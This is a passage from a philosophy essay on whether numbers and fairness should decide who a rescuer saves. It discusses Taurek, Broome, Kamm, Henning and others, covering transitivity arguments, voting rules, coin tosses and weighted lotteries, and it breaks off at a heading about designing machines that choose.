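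On the textual question, Doggett seems to be right. But both views have defenders, and they give a rescuer different advice. If she has to randomize, the person who is alone has a claim to a real chance of survival. If she may save either side, she can simply give the drug to the five, as long as she doesn't think she had to. (Doggett adds that she still may not pick people for being rich or clever.)

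### Aaron, Alex and Betty

Gregory Kavka, Kamm and Iwao Hirose each argued that Taurek's view conflicts with principles he should accept. Muñoz sets out their argument using a case in which half of a drug would save Aaron and the other half would save Alex, but Betty needs all of it.

1. Saving only Aaron is as good as saving only Betty. This follows from impartiality, since Aaron and Betty merely trade places.
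2. Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving only Aaron. This follows from the Pareto principle, since it is better for Alex and no different for Aaron or Betty.
3. So saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Betty. This follows from *transitivity*, the principle that an outcome at least as good as another must also be at least as good as anything the other one equals or beats.

The last step follows by transitivity. Suppose Taurek is right that saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. Saving only Aaron is as good as saving Betty, so it is also as good as saving Aaron and Alex. But we have already agreed that saving only Aaron is worse than saving both.

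Alex's life makes the difference in the second step, where only Alex has anything at stake, and transitivity extends the result to the comparison with Betty. The argument therefore doesn't require adding Aaron's life to Alex's. Chapman, in *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, notes that Taurek reportedly accepted the Pareto principle. If so, Taurek has to reject either impartiality or transitivity.

Weyma Lübbe tried to show that Taurek can keep transitivity. She denies that saving only Aaron is as good as saving Betty when the rescuer could have saved both Aaron and Alex. Saving only Aaron wastes half the drug and lets Alex die needlessly, whereas saving Betty uses all of it. Saving only Aaron therefore ranks last, and saving Betty can be as good as saving Aaron and Alex without contradiction.

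Muñoz agrees that it would be wrong to waste the drug, but doubts that the waste makes the outcome worse than if Betty were saved. Suppose a hundred people each need one percent of the drug, and Betty needs all of it. If the rescuer saves ninety-nine of the hundred and throws away the rest of the drug, two people die. If she saves Betty, a hundred people die. On Lübbe's view, the outcome with two deaths is worse, because one of them was needless. Taurek would also have to answer his own question of whom it is worse for, since a needless death is no worse for Alex than an unavoidable one.

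Muñoz's main objection is a case in which Lübbe's reply isn't available. Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the drug, while Betty and Boris each need half. The rescuer has five options:

| Option | Who survives | Drug wasted |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | Aaron, Alex and Alice | None |
| A2 | Aaron and Alex | One third |
| A1 | Aaron | Two thirds |
| B2 | Betty and Boris | None |
| B1 | Betty | Half |

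In A1, A2 and B1, somebody dies needlessly, so Lübbe has no reason to put A1 below B1. Two people die needlessly in A1 and only one in B1, but Taurek can't appeal to that without counting. He therefore has to say that A1 is as good as B1, and that B1 is as good as A2. But A2 is better than A1, because it is better for Alex and worse for nobody.

### Value without a single number

Muñoz concludes that Taurek has to give up transitivity, which many philosophers would consider incoherent. If each outcome has a fixed amount of goodness that we can write as one number, then "better" has to be transitive, because "greater than" is.

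A defender of Taurek has to deny part of this picture. Alex Friedman denied that the amount is fixed, so that saving Aaron can score low when we compare it with saving Aaron and Alex and higher when we compare it with saving Betty. Muñoz thinks it is truer to Taurek to deny that the value of an outcome is a single number at all. We can write a separate number for each person instead, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. In the order Aaron, Alex, Betty, the three original outcomes are:

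- Aaron and Alex survive: (1, 1, 0)
- Only Aaron survives: (1, 0, 0)
- Only Betty survives: (0, 0, 1)

We then apply the Pareto Extension rule and call one list better than another only if it is higher for someone and lower for no one. Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving only Aaron, but neither option is better or worse than saving Betty. The lists also record whose life is whose. On this view, Aaron and Betty matter equally, but one can't replace the other the way two tens can replace a twenty.

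Most of us already think about some choices this way. Someone may find that neither the coffee nor the tea is better overall, and still think so after the coffee reaches a slightly nicer temperature, even though this improves the coffee. Taurek's view is strange because no improvement is ever big enough to make one option better. Even if the rescuer could save ninety-nine more people along with Aaron, saving Betty would be no worse. Muñoz suggests a milder view, on which numbers count once the difference between the groups is large enough. Someone who held it could toss a coin between Betty and two others, but not between Betty and a hundred.

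Further trouble arises if people stand to lose different amounts. Taurek calls it natural to compare one person's loss with each other person's, and we could turn this into a rule: of two options, choose the one that avoids the largest loss to any individual. Chapman shows that this rule can go in a circle:

| Option | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 9 |
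| E | 8 | 4 | 3 |

D beats C, because Harriet would lose 7 under C and Tom would lose only 5 under D. E beats D, because Tom would lose 7 under D and nobody would lose more than 6 under E. But C beats E, because Dick would lose 6 under E and nobody would lose more than 2 under C. Whichever option the rescuer chooses, the rule ranks another above it. Taurek never adopts this rule, and he says explicitly that he isn't arguing that the person with the greatest pain must come first.

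### Before anyone knows who will be alone

Taurek lets numbers matter in some cases. In one example, a volcano is erupting on an island, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship in the area can go to the many people at the north end or the few at the south end. It would seem absurd for the captain to toss a coin and head south. Taurek grants that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he doesn't think this is because more deaths would be worse.

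He points out that the ship belongs to the islanders, not the captain, and that they may not have known beforehand which end they would be on. If so, each of them could accept a policy of saving the larger group because it gives her the best chance. If there are six islanders, each equally likely to be the one who ends up alone, that policy gives each a 5/6 chance of rescue, compared with 1/2 if the captain tosses a coin. The captain can then justify going north, even to the people left behind, by citing a policy they would all have agreed to.

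Taurek thinks this justification is often unavailable. If a few people live permanently in the south, they can see that the policy will work against them, and they might hold out for fairer terms or pay less towards the ship. Taurek would call it sophistry if the northerners told them that true morality favors the larger number. He thinks it would be less hypocritical just to force them to go along.

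Barnett's *Save the Five* starts from a similar case but doesn't rely on any agreement. Six strangers, numbered 1 to 6, are going to two islands. Yesterday someone rolled a die, and the person whose number came up will be alone on the smaller island. The rescuer doesn't know the result and can send a ship to only one island.

Barnett first considers a case with one person to save. The rescuer has two buttons. Button *s* saves person 1 only if the die showed 1, and button *b* saves person 1 only if it didn't. She should clearly press *b*, which gives person 1 a 5/6 chance of being saved rather than 1/6.

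Now suppose she can make this choice separately for each of the six. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and these are four of them:

| Buttons | What happens | Chances of survival |
|---|---|---|
| *s* for everyone | Only the person whose number came up survives | 1/6 each |
| *b* for person 1, *s* for the rest | Nobody survives if the die showed 1; otherwise two people do | 5/6 for person 1, 1/6 for the rest |
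| *s* for person 1, *b* for the rest | All six survive if the die showed 1; otherwise four do | 1/6 for person 1, 5/6 for the rest |
| *b* for everyone | Everyone survives except the person whose number came up | 5/6 each |

Pressing *s* for everyone amounts to sending the ship to the smaller island, and pressing *b* for everyone amounts to sending it to the bigger one. In any combination with at least one *s*, changing that *s* to *b* raises one person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Barnett's premise is that we should raise a person's chance of surviving whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. This rules out every combination except *b* for everyone, so by considering each person separately, the rescuer reaches the conclusion that she should save the five.

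A follower of Taurek can respond in two ways. On what Barnett calls the *hard line*, the rescuer doesn't have to save the five even in this case. But then she may leave someone with a 1/6 chance when she could give that person 5/6 without making anyone worse off, which is close to denying that we have to rescue people at all. A hard-liner could say that she should press *b* for everyone when there are 64 options but may choose either island when there are only two. But it would be odd if losing 62 options she was never going to choose released her from the duty. A hard-liner could instead prefer *s* for person 1 and *b* for the rest, because it might save all six. This gives up most of person 1's chance of survival so that, if person 1 survives, everyone else does too.

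On the *soft line*, the rescuer has to save the five while she doesn't know who is where, but not once she knows who would die. Barnett asks what she would have to learn. Suppose she finds out that the person on the smaller island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. It is hard to believe that this cancels her duty, and learning a full name, a photograph or a social security number doesn't seem much more likely to. Perhaps knowing a great deal about each person's life would. But then she should still save the five when all six are strangers, and Taurek's view applies only when she knows them all well and has no special concern for any of them, which must be rare.

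Barnett's argument may be weakest in assuming that only the rescuer's knowledge matters. The person on the smaller island knows where she is by the time the ship leaves, and it may not console her that, for all the rescuer knew, she had a 5/6 chance of being saved. But a rescuer, like a doctor, has to act on her own evidence, and it would be strange if her duty changed because the strangers had learned something she hadn't. The argument is therefore hard to resist when the rescuer knows almost nothing about the people involved.

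### Letting the patients vote

Henning also thinks that numbers count, but denies that several people's interests add up to something weightier. He argues that if your life is at stake, you have a claim to a say in the decision as well as a claim to help. The boat can't go to both islands, so the castaways' claims to help conflict, but they can all have equal influence if each gets one vote.

He relies on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. When there are two options, majority rule is the only voting method that meets four conditions:

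- It always gives a single verdict, which may be a tie.
- It doesn't matter who casts which vote (*anonymity*).
- Neither option gets special treatment (*neutrality*).
- If the vote is tied and one person changes her mind in favor of an option, that option wins (*positive responsiveness*).

If each castaway votes for her own island, the larger group wins. But the rescuer's duty is strictly to follow the vote, so if the castaways radio her to say that most of them want a fair lottery, she should hold one, even if she thinks they are making a tragic mistake. If she can't reach them, she should do what they would probably choose. Henning compares this to telling firefighters to save a friend's stamp collection instead of her diary because you know she would choose the stamps, even if you are sure she would be better off with the diary.

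Drawing one ballot at random would also seem to give everyone an equal say. Henning replies that if chances matter this much, people should be able to vote on the chances, which would let voters manipulate the result. Suppose eight of nine voters want to give one island a 90% chance, and the ninth wants 80%. If she votes for 0%, she gets the overall chance she wants, 8/9 × 90% = 80%.

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) questions whether equality can settle the dispute. Parfit ended his reply to Taurek, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek thought equality supported his own side, and that a policy of saving the larger group shows no more equal concern than a policy of saving people in order of IQ.

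Muñoz thinks they are both wrong. Under majority rule, Aaron and Alex outvote Betty. Under *unanimity rule*, an option wins only if everybody prefers it, so Betty can block the other two and they can block her. Unanimity rule resembles Taurek's view that no group is ever large enough to create a duty to abandon one person. Both rules are anonymous and give everyone equal power. They differ in responsiveness, because one more vote for Aaron's side doesn't break a tie under unanimity rule.

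Kamm argued that responsiveness is part of equality. If Aaron's interest balances Betty's, and adding Alex to Aaron's side makes no difference, it looks as if Alex hasn't counted. Muñoz answers that Alex does count, because he has the same veto as everyone else. Majority rule gives people more power to break ties, while unanimity rule gives them more power to create ties. The idea of equality doesn't determine which power matters more. Henning assumes responsiveness because it is plausible, without deriving it from equality.

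Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman offered another argument based on equality. If a commander can send armor either to an outpost with one soldier or to an outpost with five, they think the commander should send it to the five, because this comes closer to giving everyone an equal share. Muñoz points out that on one natural measure of inequality, which adds up the differences between each pair of people, the two distributions are equally unequal, with five unequal pairs each. Giving nobody armor would leave no unequal pairs, but that can't be what the commander should aim for.

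Muñoz ends by conjecturing that no convincing argument from neutral premises will show whether the numbers should count. He may be right that equality can't show it. Barnett quotes the conjecture and disagrees, which seems justified in cases involving strangers. Taurek's allies can reject the premise about one person's chance of survival, but their opponents are hardly the only people who would accept it.

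### One against one

On all of these arguments, the choice between saving one person and saving another is a tie. Kavka, Kamm and Hirose need that tie for their first step, and Alex breaks it only because he is a third person. In a version of Barnett's case with two people and a coin instead of a die, each person has a 1/2 chance whichever button the rescuer presses, so she can't improve anyone's chance. One vote against one is a tie under both majority rule and unanimity rule. So in the equal-stakes case, where Ana and Ben would each go from 30 to 60, someone can accept any of these arguments and still not know whom to save.

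In the original case, Ana would gain 40 and Ben would gain 20, so impartiality no longer makes the two rescues equally good. With one person on each side, only the stakes can favor Ana or Ben. Henning suggests that when stakes differ, we might weight each vote by the strength of the voter's interest, so that enough people who would each lose a leg could outvote one person who would die. If a bigger gain makes an interest stronger, Ana outvotes Ben by 40 to 20. If being worse off makes it stronger, Ben could win. The rescuer can't weight the votes until she has answered her original question of which matters more.

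## Claims, coins and weighted lotteries

Someone who adds up well-being or counts votes is looking for the side with the larger total, and the other side then gets nothing. In "Fairness" (1990), John Broome starts by asking instead how the rescuer should treat the two patients relative to each other if she owes something to both and can't give it to both.

### What makes a reason a claim

A rescuer could have several reasons to give Ana the dose. Ana would gain a lot from it, she might be a nurse who will save other people, and her recovery might please the hospital's donors. Broome calls a reason a claim only if it is a duty owed to Ana herself. A rescuer who forgets about the donors may be making a mistake, but she isn't failing in a duty to Ana.

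Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, though not every need creates a claim. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion for dinner. She may have a claim on a neighbor she has helped, but hardly anyone else owes her an onion. Neither Ana nor Ben owns the dose, and the rescuer has promised them nothing, so their claims presumably come from their need for it.

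Broome thinks we should satisfy people's claims, and also that we should do so in proportion to their strength. He uses "fairness" only for the second requirement. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, gives a formula for it. If *s*(Ana) and *s*(Ben) are the strengths of their claims, Ana's fair share is *s*(Ana) ÷ (*s*(Ana) + *s*(Ben)). Sacks of grain are easy to divide this way. Two people with equal claims get half each, and if one claim is twice as strong as the other, the shares are two thirds and one third.

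This makes fairness purely comparative, with the odd result that the rescuer would be perfectly fair to two equal claimants by pouring the medicine away. Piller gives the example of a lecturer who marks every essay by rolling dice. The students can complain that nobody read their work, but not that the lecturer treated some of them worse than others. Similarly, the police beat the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser during the 1968 protests at Columbia University, and he supposedly said that it was unjust but not unfair, because they beat everyone. Broome can accept such results because he doesn't think we should always do what is fairest.

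### From equal claims to a coin

In the equal-stakes case, Ana and Ben would each have 30 without the dose and 60 with it, so their claims are equally strong. The rescuer has three options:

| Option | Do both have the same chance? | Do both get the same result? | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste the dose | Yes (none) | Yes | 60 |
| Toss a coin | Yes | No | 90 |
| Give it to Ana | No | No | 90 |

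Wasting the dose is the fairest option, but somebody then loses 30 points, which is most of what the cure is for. Broome would say that this loss outweighs the unfairness of saving only one patient. The rescuer can reduce that unfairness, though not remove it, by tossing a coin to give each patient the same chance. This is fairer than giving the dose to Ana and does as much good, so the rescuer should do it. A utilitarian sees no difference between tossing the coin and giving the dose to Ana, and Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach to random selection is inadequate.

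The argument depends on how much good the dose would do. Piller imagines children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the toss. On Broome's theory their preference has some basis, since a toss is always less fair than giving nobody anything. It is hard to imagine Ana or Ben preferring that nobody get the cure rather than the other win it.

Broome describes a chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of a claim. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Tim Henning takes this to mean that a chance is a substitute good, like a small piece of the dose, and objects with an example about several hungry people and one can of food. If someone hands out can openers first and then decides who gets the can, everybody will want an opener. But nobody is better off than if the winner had received the can and an opener together, and it would be a mean joke to console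 the losers with their openers. Henning thinks chances are similar. Suppose the rescuer has already written down a name, and Ben thinks it equally likely to be his or Ana's. As far as he can tell, his prospects are as good as they would be with a coin toss. Having had a chance also does him no good once he has lost.

Piller replies that Broome's argument doesn't require the chance to be good for Ben. Giving people chances is one way of treating them, and deciding who gets the dose is another. Tossing a coin treats Ana and Ben equally in the first way, even if the loser gets nothing out of it. This is a better theory than the one Henning attacks, but it raises the question of whether a coin is needed, since the rescuer could also treat them equally by ignoring everything that distinguishes them and just picking one.

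### The one on the left

Suppose the rescuer saves whoever is lying on the left. Henning doubts that this is wrong. A common defense of lotteries is that they keep bad reasons, such as racism or favoritism, out of the decision, but so would saving the person whose birthday comes next or whoever blinks first. She can also just pick someone, as we do when we ask one stranger in a crowd for the time without thinking he is more deserving than the others. Henning wouldn't mind even if it turned out that she nearly always picked the person in the brightest shirt.

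If she settles on the left before looking, the rule works much like the birthday rule. But if she has already seen that Ana is on the left, choosing "left" is choosing Ana, and we would have to trust that she had no worse reason for it.

Henning thinks that if we don't trust a rescuer to choose between people with equal claims, we have to do much more than flip a coin in those cases. A sexist rescuer will judge that a woman needs the medicine less than a man even when they need it equally, so he will never notice the tie. If the danger of hidden bias means that we can't let people pick, it seems we can't let them judge need either, and should use lotteries for everything.

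But we don't have to treat these two dangers alike. If we replace judgments of need with lotteries, people in desperate need will lose to people who could have waited. We lose nothing by tossing a coin instead of picking between people with equal claims. A modest suspicion of bias can therefore justify the coin without justifying lotteries everywhere.

The hard case is a rescuer who we know is impartial. Saunders would still point to the equal chance here, and argues that it can be a reason to prefer a lottery we set up ourselves to a "natural" one. Henning answers that we can't assume people have a claim to an equal chance when that is what we are trying to prove. Henning is right, and Broome's argument won't convince someone who sees nothing to regret in an honest pick. But if there is even a weak case for giving Ben a chance, it is enough, because flipping a coin has no drawback. Picking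 the person on the left is a much smaller wrong than picking Ana for her face, and perhaps isn't wrong at all if there is no time to find a coin.

### When one claim is stronger

Broome thinks fairness can call for a lottery even when claims are unequal. If two people are equally needy, each should have a 50% chance of getting the good. If one of them then becomes very slightly less needy, Broome finds it implausible that she should have no chance at all. He also argues that if the slightest difference between claims could remove the case for a lottery, his theory would hardly ever apply and fairness would be a trivial value, which he denies. Weaker claims need some satisfaction, and when we can't divide the good, that means some chance of getting it. So he proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of her claim.

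In the original case, if gains measure the strength of claims, Ana's chance is 40 ÷ 60 = 2/3 and Ben's is 20 ÷ 60 = 1/3. The expected total is 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 70 = 83.3 points of well-being. That is 6.7 points less than always saving Ana, which gives 90, while a fair coin gives 10 points less.

In general, if the larger gain is *g* and the smaller is *h*, the expected loss from using the weighted lottery is *h*(*g* − *h*) ÷ (*g* + *h*). The loss is small when the gains are nearly equal, since it matters little who wins, and also when one gain is tiny, since that person is unlikely to win. It is greatest when the smaller gain is about 41% of the larger, but even then it is only about 17% of the larger gain. Ana and Ben's gains of 40 and 20 are close to this worst case.

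It isn't obvious that gains should measure claims, though. Ben is worse off, which may strengthen his claim. Or perhaps, as Piller suggests, sick people have a claim to treatment rather than to a long life, in which case the size of the gain may be irrelevant. Each view leads to a different lottery:

| What measures a claim | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Expected total | Cost compared with saving Ana |
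|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in well-being | 67% | 33% | 83.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain, with mild priority to the worse off (square roots) | 61% | 39% | 82.2 | 7.8 |
| Need for treatment, the same for both | 50% | 50% | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| Gain, with strong priority to the worse off (−1/*x*) | 43% | 57% | 78.6 | 11.4 |

So a rescuer who uses a weighted lottery must still decide how much it matters that Ben is worse off. Public health planners face the same choice. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) illustrates the conflict in his title with the treatment of disabilities in Oregon's plan for rationing medical care. If a disability reduces how much a patient would gain from treatment, measuring claims by gains also reduces that patient's chance of being treated.

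Brad Hooker objects to giving weak claims any chance. Suppose one person needs a medicine to survive, another needs it to save a little finger, and a life is a thousand times as important as a finger. In a weighted lottery, the second person has about one chance in a thousand of winning the medicine, in which case the first dies. The expected loss of well-being is only about one finger's worth, but Hooker sees nothing unfair in simply saving the life.

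Piller agrees about the finger case and thinks Broome can too. A weighted lottery gives people the right chances, but the weaker claimant may win, which is more unfair than the stronger claimant winning. The rescuer has to weigh the unfairness of denying the weaker claimant a chance against the risk of that more unfair result. Piller would hold the lottery if the chances were 51% and 49%, but if they were 90% and 10%, he would give the good to the person with the stronger claim. He also notes that Broome recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

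Piller's verdict depends on how bad each kind of unfairness is. Suppose we measure the unfairness of abolishing the lottery by the chance the weaker claimant loses, and the unfairness of risking the wrong result by that same chance times the gap between the claims. With chances of 90% and 10%, the unfairness is 0.10 without the lottery and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 with it. The lottery is fairer, and on this measure it always will be, because the gap is never more than 1. To reach Piller's verdict, we have to count satisfying a much weaker claim as worse than the gap alone suggests. That may well be right, but proportionality doesn't imply it or determine whether claims of two to one, like Ana's and Ben's, are roughly equal.

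### Letting the stronger complaint win

Scanlon and Frances Kamm compare people's claims in pairs instead. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. We test this by asking what complaint each individual would have under each principle. In his best-known example, Jones is getting agonizing electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can stop them only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. However many people are watching, no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's, so we should switch off the power.

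If the strength of a complaint depends on what each patient stands to lose, Ana's complaint against dying is twice as strong as Ben's, so she gets the dose and he gets no chance. A defender of this approach can say that the rescuer took Ben's claim into account by comparing it with Ana's and finding it weaker. Broome would say that the rescuer simply overrode it. If Ben's being worse off also counts, his complaint might be the stronger one, and then he would get the dose and Ana would get no chance.

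Comparing in pairs avoids the 6.7-point loss when we measure complaints by gains, and it gives the natural answer about the finger. It is weakest when claims are nearly equal. If Ana would gain 20.1 and Ben 20, she gets everything because of a difference that neither would notice. Many of us share Broome's sense that this treats Ben badly. We can consistently think so and still deny the person with the bad finger a chance if a lottery is appropriate only when the claims are close. But then there has to be some point, probably a vague one, at which the weaker claim no longer justifies a chance.

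### Weighted lotteries between groups

The one-against-five case is different, because everybody's claim is equally strong. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) rejects Kamm's arguments for three procedures she thinks are fair ways of choosing between one person and five. He thinks tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without a toss, because the good of saving them outweighs the unfairness to the one.

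Others want a compromise, a lottery in which each group's chance of being saved is proportional to its size. Kamm objected that flipping a coin ignores anyone who joins one of the sides. Adams (2020) explains in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* that always saving the larger group can ignore people too. If the choice is between one person and three, and a second person joins the one, the rescuer still saves the three. In a proportional lottery, every new arrival changes the chances.

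Jens Timmermann gets the same chances by giving a ticket to each person rather than to each group. The rescuer draws one name, saves that person, and then saves anyone else she still can. If the choice is between one person and five, the five have a 5/6 chance of being saved. On average 4.3 people survive, compared with 3 if she tosses a coin and 5 if she simply saves the larger group.

Iwao Hirose objects that people's chances shouldn't pool in this way. In the earlier case, half of the drug would save Aaron and the other half Alex, while Betty needs all of it. If everyone should have a 1/3 chance, we could save Betty with probability 1/3, save both men with probability 1/3, and otherwise save nobody. The obvious way to avoid that waste is to give each side a 1/2 chance, which amounts to tossing a coin. And if chances do pool, we could just as well draw the name of someone *not* to save.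 If we drew either man's name, both men would die, so Betty would have a 2/3 chance of living and the men only 1/3.

Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, argues that neither objection succeeds and that together they suggest a new argument for weighted lotteries. Draw one name at a time for who will not be saved, without pooling:

1. With probability 1/3, the name is Betty's. Nobody is now in conflict, so we save both men.
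2. With probability 1/3, it is Aaron's. We then toss a coin between Betty and Alex, who each win with probability 1/6.
3. With probability 1/3, it is Alex's. We toss a coin between Betty and Aaron, again with probability 1/6 each.

If we draw one of the three people at random, Betty is saved with probability 1/3. Otherwise we draw one of the men, and since saving the other as well makes nobody worse off, we save both. The men therefore survive with probability 2/3, so the proportional lottery is a fair draw plus the Pareto principle. This answers Hirose's objections, although someone who favors the coin can still ask why we should begin by drawing individuals when the only real options are to save Betty or to save the two men.

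Adams has a different objection. John sees one person on a rock and two on another, and holds a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3. The single person wins. John then notices a third person on the second rock and holds a new lottery with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, which the second rock wins. Finally he notices one more person on each rock, making it two against four. His first lottery had the right proportions for these numbers, so it seems he should respect its result and swim back to the first rock. But it is hard to see how adding one equally important person to each side could reverse his duty. The objection works only if getting the proportions right is all that matters. On Timmermann's version, the people John hadn't seen never had a ticket, so he has to draw again.

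Choosing fairly is more complicated when groups overlap. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, distinguish comparative fairness (how we treat people's claims relative to each other) from absolute fairness (how many claims we satisfy). They discuss a case from Gerard Vong in which we can save people 1–500, people 501–1,000, or any two of the thousand. If we keep drawing names in Timmermann's way, we are slightly more likely to save two people (50.05%) than five hundred. Vong calls this clearly unfair and proposes a more elaborate lottery, in which the chance of saving 500 people is about 67%.

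But as Tank and colleagues point out, if we change the pairs to trios, Vong's lottery gives the large groups only about 25%. They also show that no lottery can guarantee larger groups a better chance if everyone has equal influence on the result. Suppose we can save either any three of four people or two others. The two have a third of the influence between them, so their group gets a 1/3 chance. The four possible trios must split the other 2/3 equally, so each gets 1/6, although a trio is larger than a pair.

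Tank and colleagues conclude that absolute fairness is a matter of degree. One possible measure of it is the expected number of people saved, divided by the largest number we could save. In the one-against-five case, tossing a coin scores 0.6, the proportional lottery 0.87 and saving the five 1. Saving the largest group always scores 1, so any argument for a lottery has to rest on comparative fairness.

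Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that giving each person a chance and saving more people both have value, and that we should weigh them case by case. He would probably toss a coin between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001. On average, tossing the coin saves half a life fewer than choosing the larger group, exactly as it does with one against two. If the toss seems more reasonable in the larger case, that may be because it gives a million people a chance of survival instead of one, for the same average loss.

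### Kamm's sore throat

Lawlor's extra person has a life at stake, but Kamm asks about a much smaller benefit. In her case, we can either save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think we should still toss a coin, although the second option is better by any rule that adds up well-being, and by leximin too.

Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, explain this judgment without claiming to prove it right. Without the sore throat, fairness would require a coin toss, which would give each of the two people a 50% chance of living. If the sore throat decides who is saved, one of them has to give up that chance so that somebody's sore throat can be relieved. No number of sore throats could outweigh a 50% chance of life, so a sore throat shouldn't break the tie.

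On this explanation, a benefit can break a tie between two lives without being comparable to a life. It only needs to be comparable to a 50% chance of one, which is what a coin toss would give each person. Kamm thinks we should save one life rather than prevent any number of people from losing the use of a leg, but that saving one person's leg could still decide which of two people to save. These views are hard to understand together unless a tiebreaker only has to compete with the coin toss, rather than be the sort of thing that could outweigh a death.

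The explanation also affects more complicated cases. Suppose that one death balances ten severe illnesses, that ten severe illnesses balance a thousand mild ones, and that we should save one person from death rather than 1,001 people from mild illness. Now add ten people with severe illnesses to each group. Some philosophers say we should switch to saving the second group, because its ten severe illnesses balance the death and its 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the first group's ten severe ones. Bourguignon and Mossé point out that only one mild illness is left unbalanced, so it would decide whether someone dies. Anyone who thinks a mild illness shouldn't decide that should still save the first group.

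They are less sure what to say when many lives compete. If we can save only one of a million people, a fair lottery gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and perhaps that is too small to outweigh a sore throat. Or perhaps a fair chance matters however small it is, and choosing on the basis of the sore throat wrongs nearly a million people instead of one.

The few pleasant afternoons that raised Ana's number from 60 to 61 seem very much like a sore throat. Tossing a coin would give up half a point of well-being on average, while giving Ana the dose outright would deny Ben a half chance of gaining 30, which is worth 15 points to him. The rescuer can agree that saving Ana would be slightly better and still think she owes them a coin toss. In the original case, Ana's advantage is 20 points, and a half chance of the cure is worth only 10 to Ben. If the test applies to a patient's own larger gain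 as well as to a third person's benefit, Ana's advantage is big enough to break the tie, unless Ben's being worse off offsets it.

### Unfairness as a harm

These arguments all treat fairness as something to weigh against well-being. Broome thinks the two partly overlap, because he counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. If the rescuer gives Ana the dose on a whim, Ben's life goes worse both because he dies and because he is treated unfairly.

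Suppose, in the equal-stakes case, that losing without a chance lowers a patient's well-being by 10 points, and that losing the toss of a fair coin still lowers it by 4, because even a toss isn't perfectly fair. Total well-being is 60 + (30 − 10) = 80 if the rescuer picks Ana, and 60 + (30 − 4) = 86 if the rescuer tosses a coin. A utilitarian can now recommend the coin. This also answers Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, because the outcome in which Ana wins a toss is no longer the same as the one in which she gets the dose directly. Welfarists can keep their view that only well-being makes outcomes better or worse. With unequal stakes, the weighted lottery is better than saving Ana outright if it reduces the average harm from unfairness by more than 6.7 points.

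One drawback of the proposal is that it fits some theories of well-being better than others. A list theorist can add unfair treatment to the list of bad things, next to betrayal and deception. A desire theorist can count it as bad for Ben if he wants to be treated fairly. But if Ben is unconscious and never learns that the rescuer chose on a whim, his life contains no less pleasure than if he had lost a coin toss, so a hedonist has to say that the whim did him no harm.

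Another problem is that the easy case becomes harder. The Pareto principle used to rule out wasting the dose. But if unfairness harms Ben, he is slightly better off when nobody gets the dose than when Ana does, so the principle doesn't apply. We can still say that Ana's 40 points matter more than the harm to Ben, but we now need a rule for weighing one against the other, even to show that the rescuer shouldn't throw the medicine away.

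We also can't fill in the table until we know what is fair. The rescuer would have to measure everything else first, work out the strength of each claim, decide which way of choosing is fairest, subtract something for any unfairness, and then add up the total. This isn't circular, but some of the numbers depend on a theory of fairness, so a rescuer who reads the answer off the finished table is relying on that theory as well as on a theory of well-being.

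Fairness does depend on well-being in another way, since Ana's need for the dose affects the strength of her claim. But the principle that we should satisfy claims in proportion to their strength isn't part of hedonism or any other theory of well-being, and some claims have little to do with need. In one of Piller's examples, two people finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one did far more of the work, she has the stronger claim to the free afternoon, even if they would enjoy it equally.

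### Measuring a claim

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can work out the chances for a weighted lottery. Someone who will otherwise lose an arm clearly has a stronger claim than someone who will otherwise lose a finger, but is it three times as strong, or thirty? They think fairness can't require a calculation that is impossible or nearly impossible.

Sharadin replies that the lottery needs only the ratio between claims, which we often know. Two people who will both die without a medicine have equal claims, whatever number we give them. He adds that the objection would apply equally to dividing grain. Nobody thinks we should give all the grain to the person with the slightly stronger claim, so any plausible theory of fair division has to measure claims somehow. If we sometimes can't measure them, that may show only that we can't always be perfectly fair. Similarly, people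 rarely know exactly how confident they are in their own beliefs, but that doesn't refute the rules of probability, and they can use rough methods instead.

Piller has a suggestion for people who think there is no exact ratio to find. He would give the person with the bad arm a chance somewhere between about 75% and 98%, and we could pick a number from that range at random and then hold the lottery. This solves less than it seems to, because if every number in the range is equally likely, that person's overall chance is 86.5%, just as if we had chosen that figure at the start.

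A better reply is that errors usually matter less in a weighted lottery than under rival rules. The comparison between Ana and Ben depends on the size of Ben's unit of well-being. If his unit is 1.8 times as large as we assumed, his gain is 36 and his chance rises from 33% to 47%. If it is 2.2 times as large, his gain is 44 and his chance is 52%. A rescuer who always satisfies the stronger claim, measured by gains, would be certain to save Ana in the first case and Ben in the second.

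## What a designer must decide before a machine can choose

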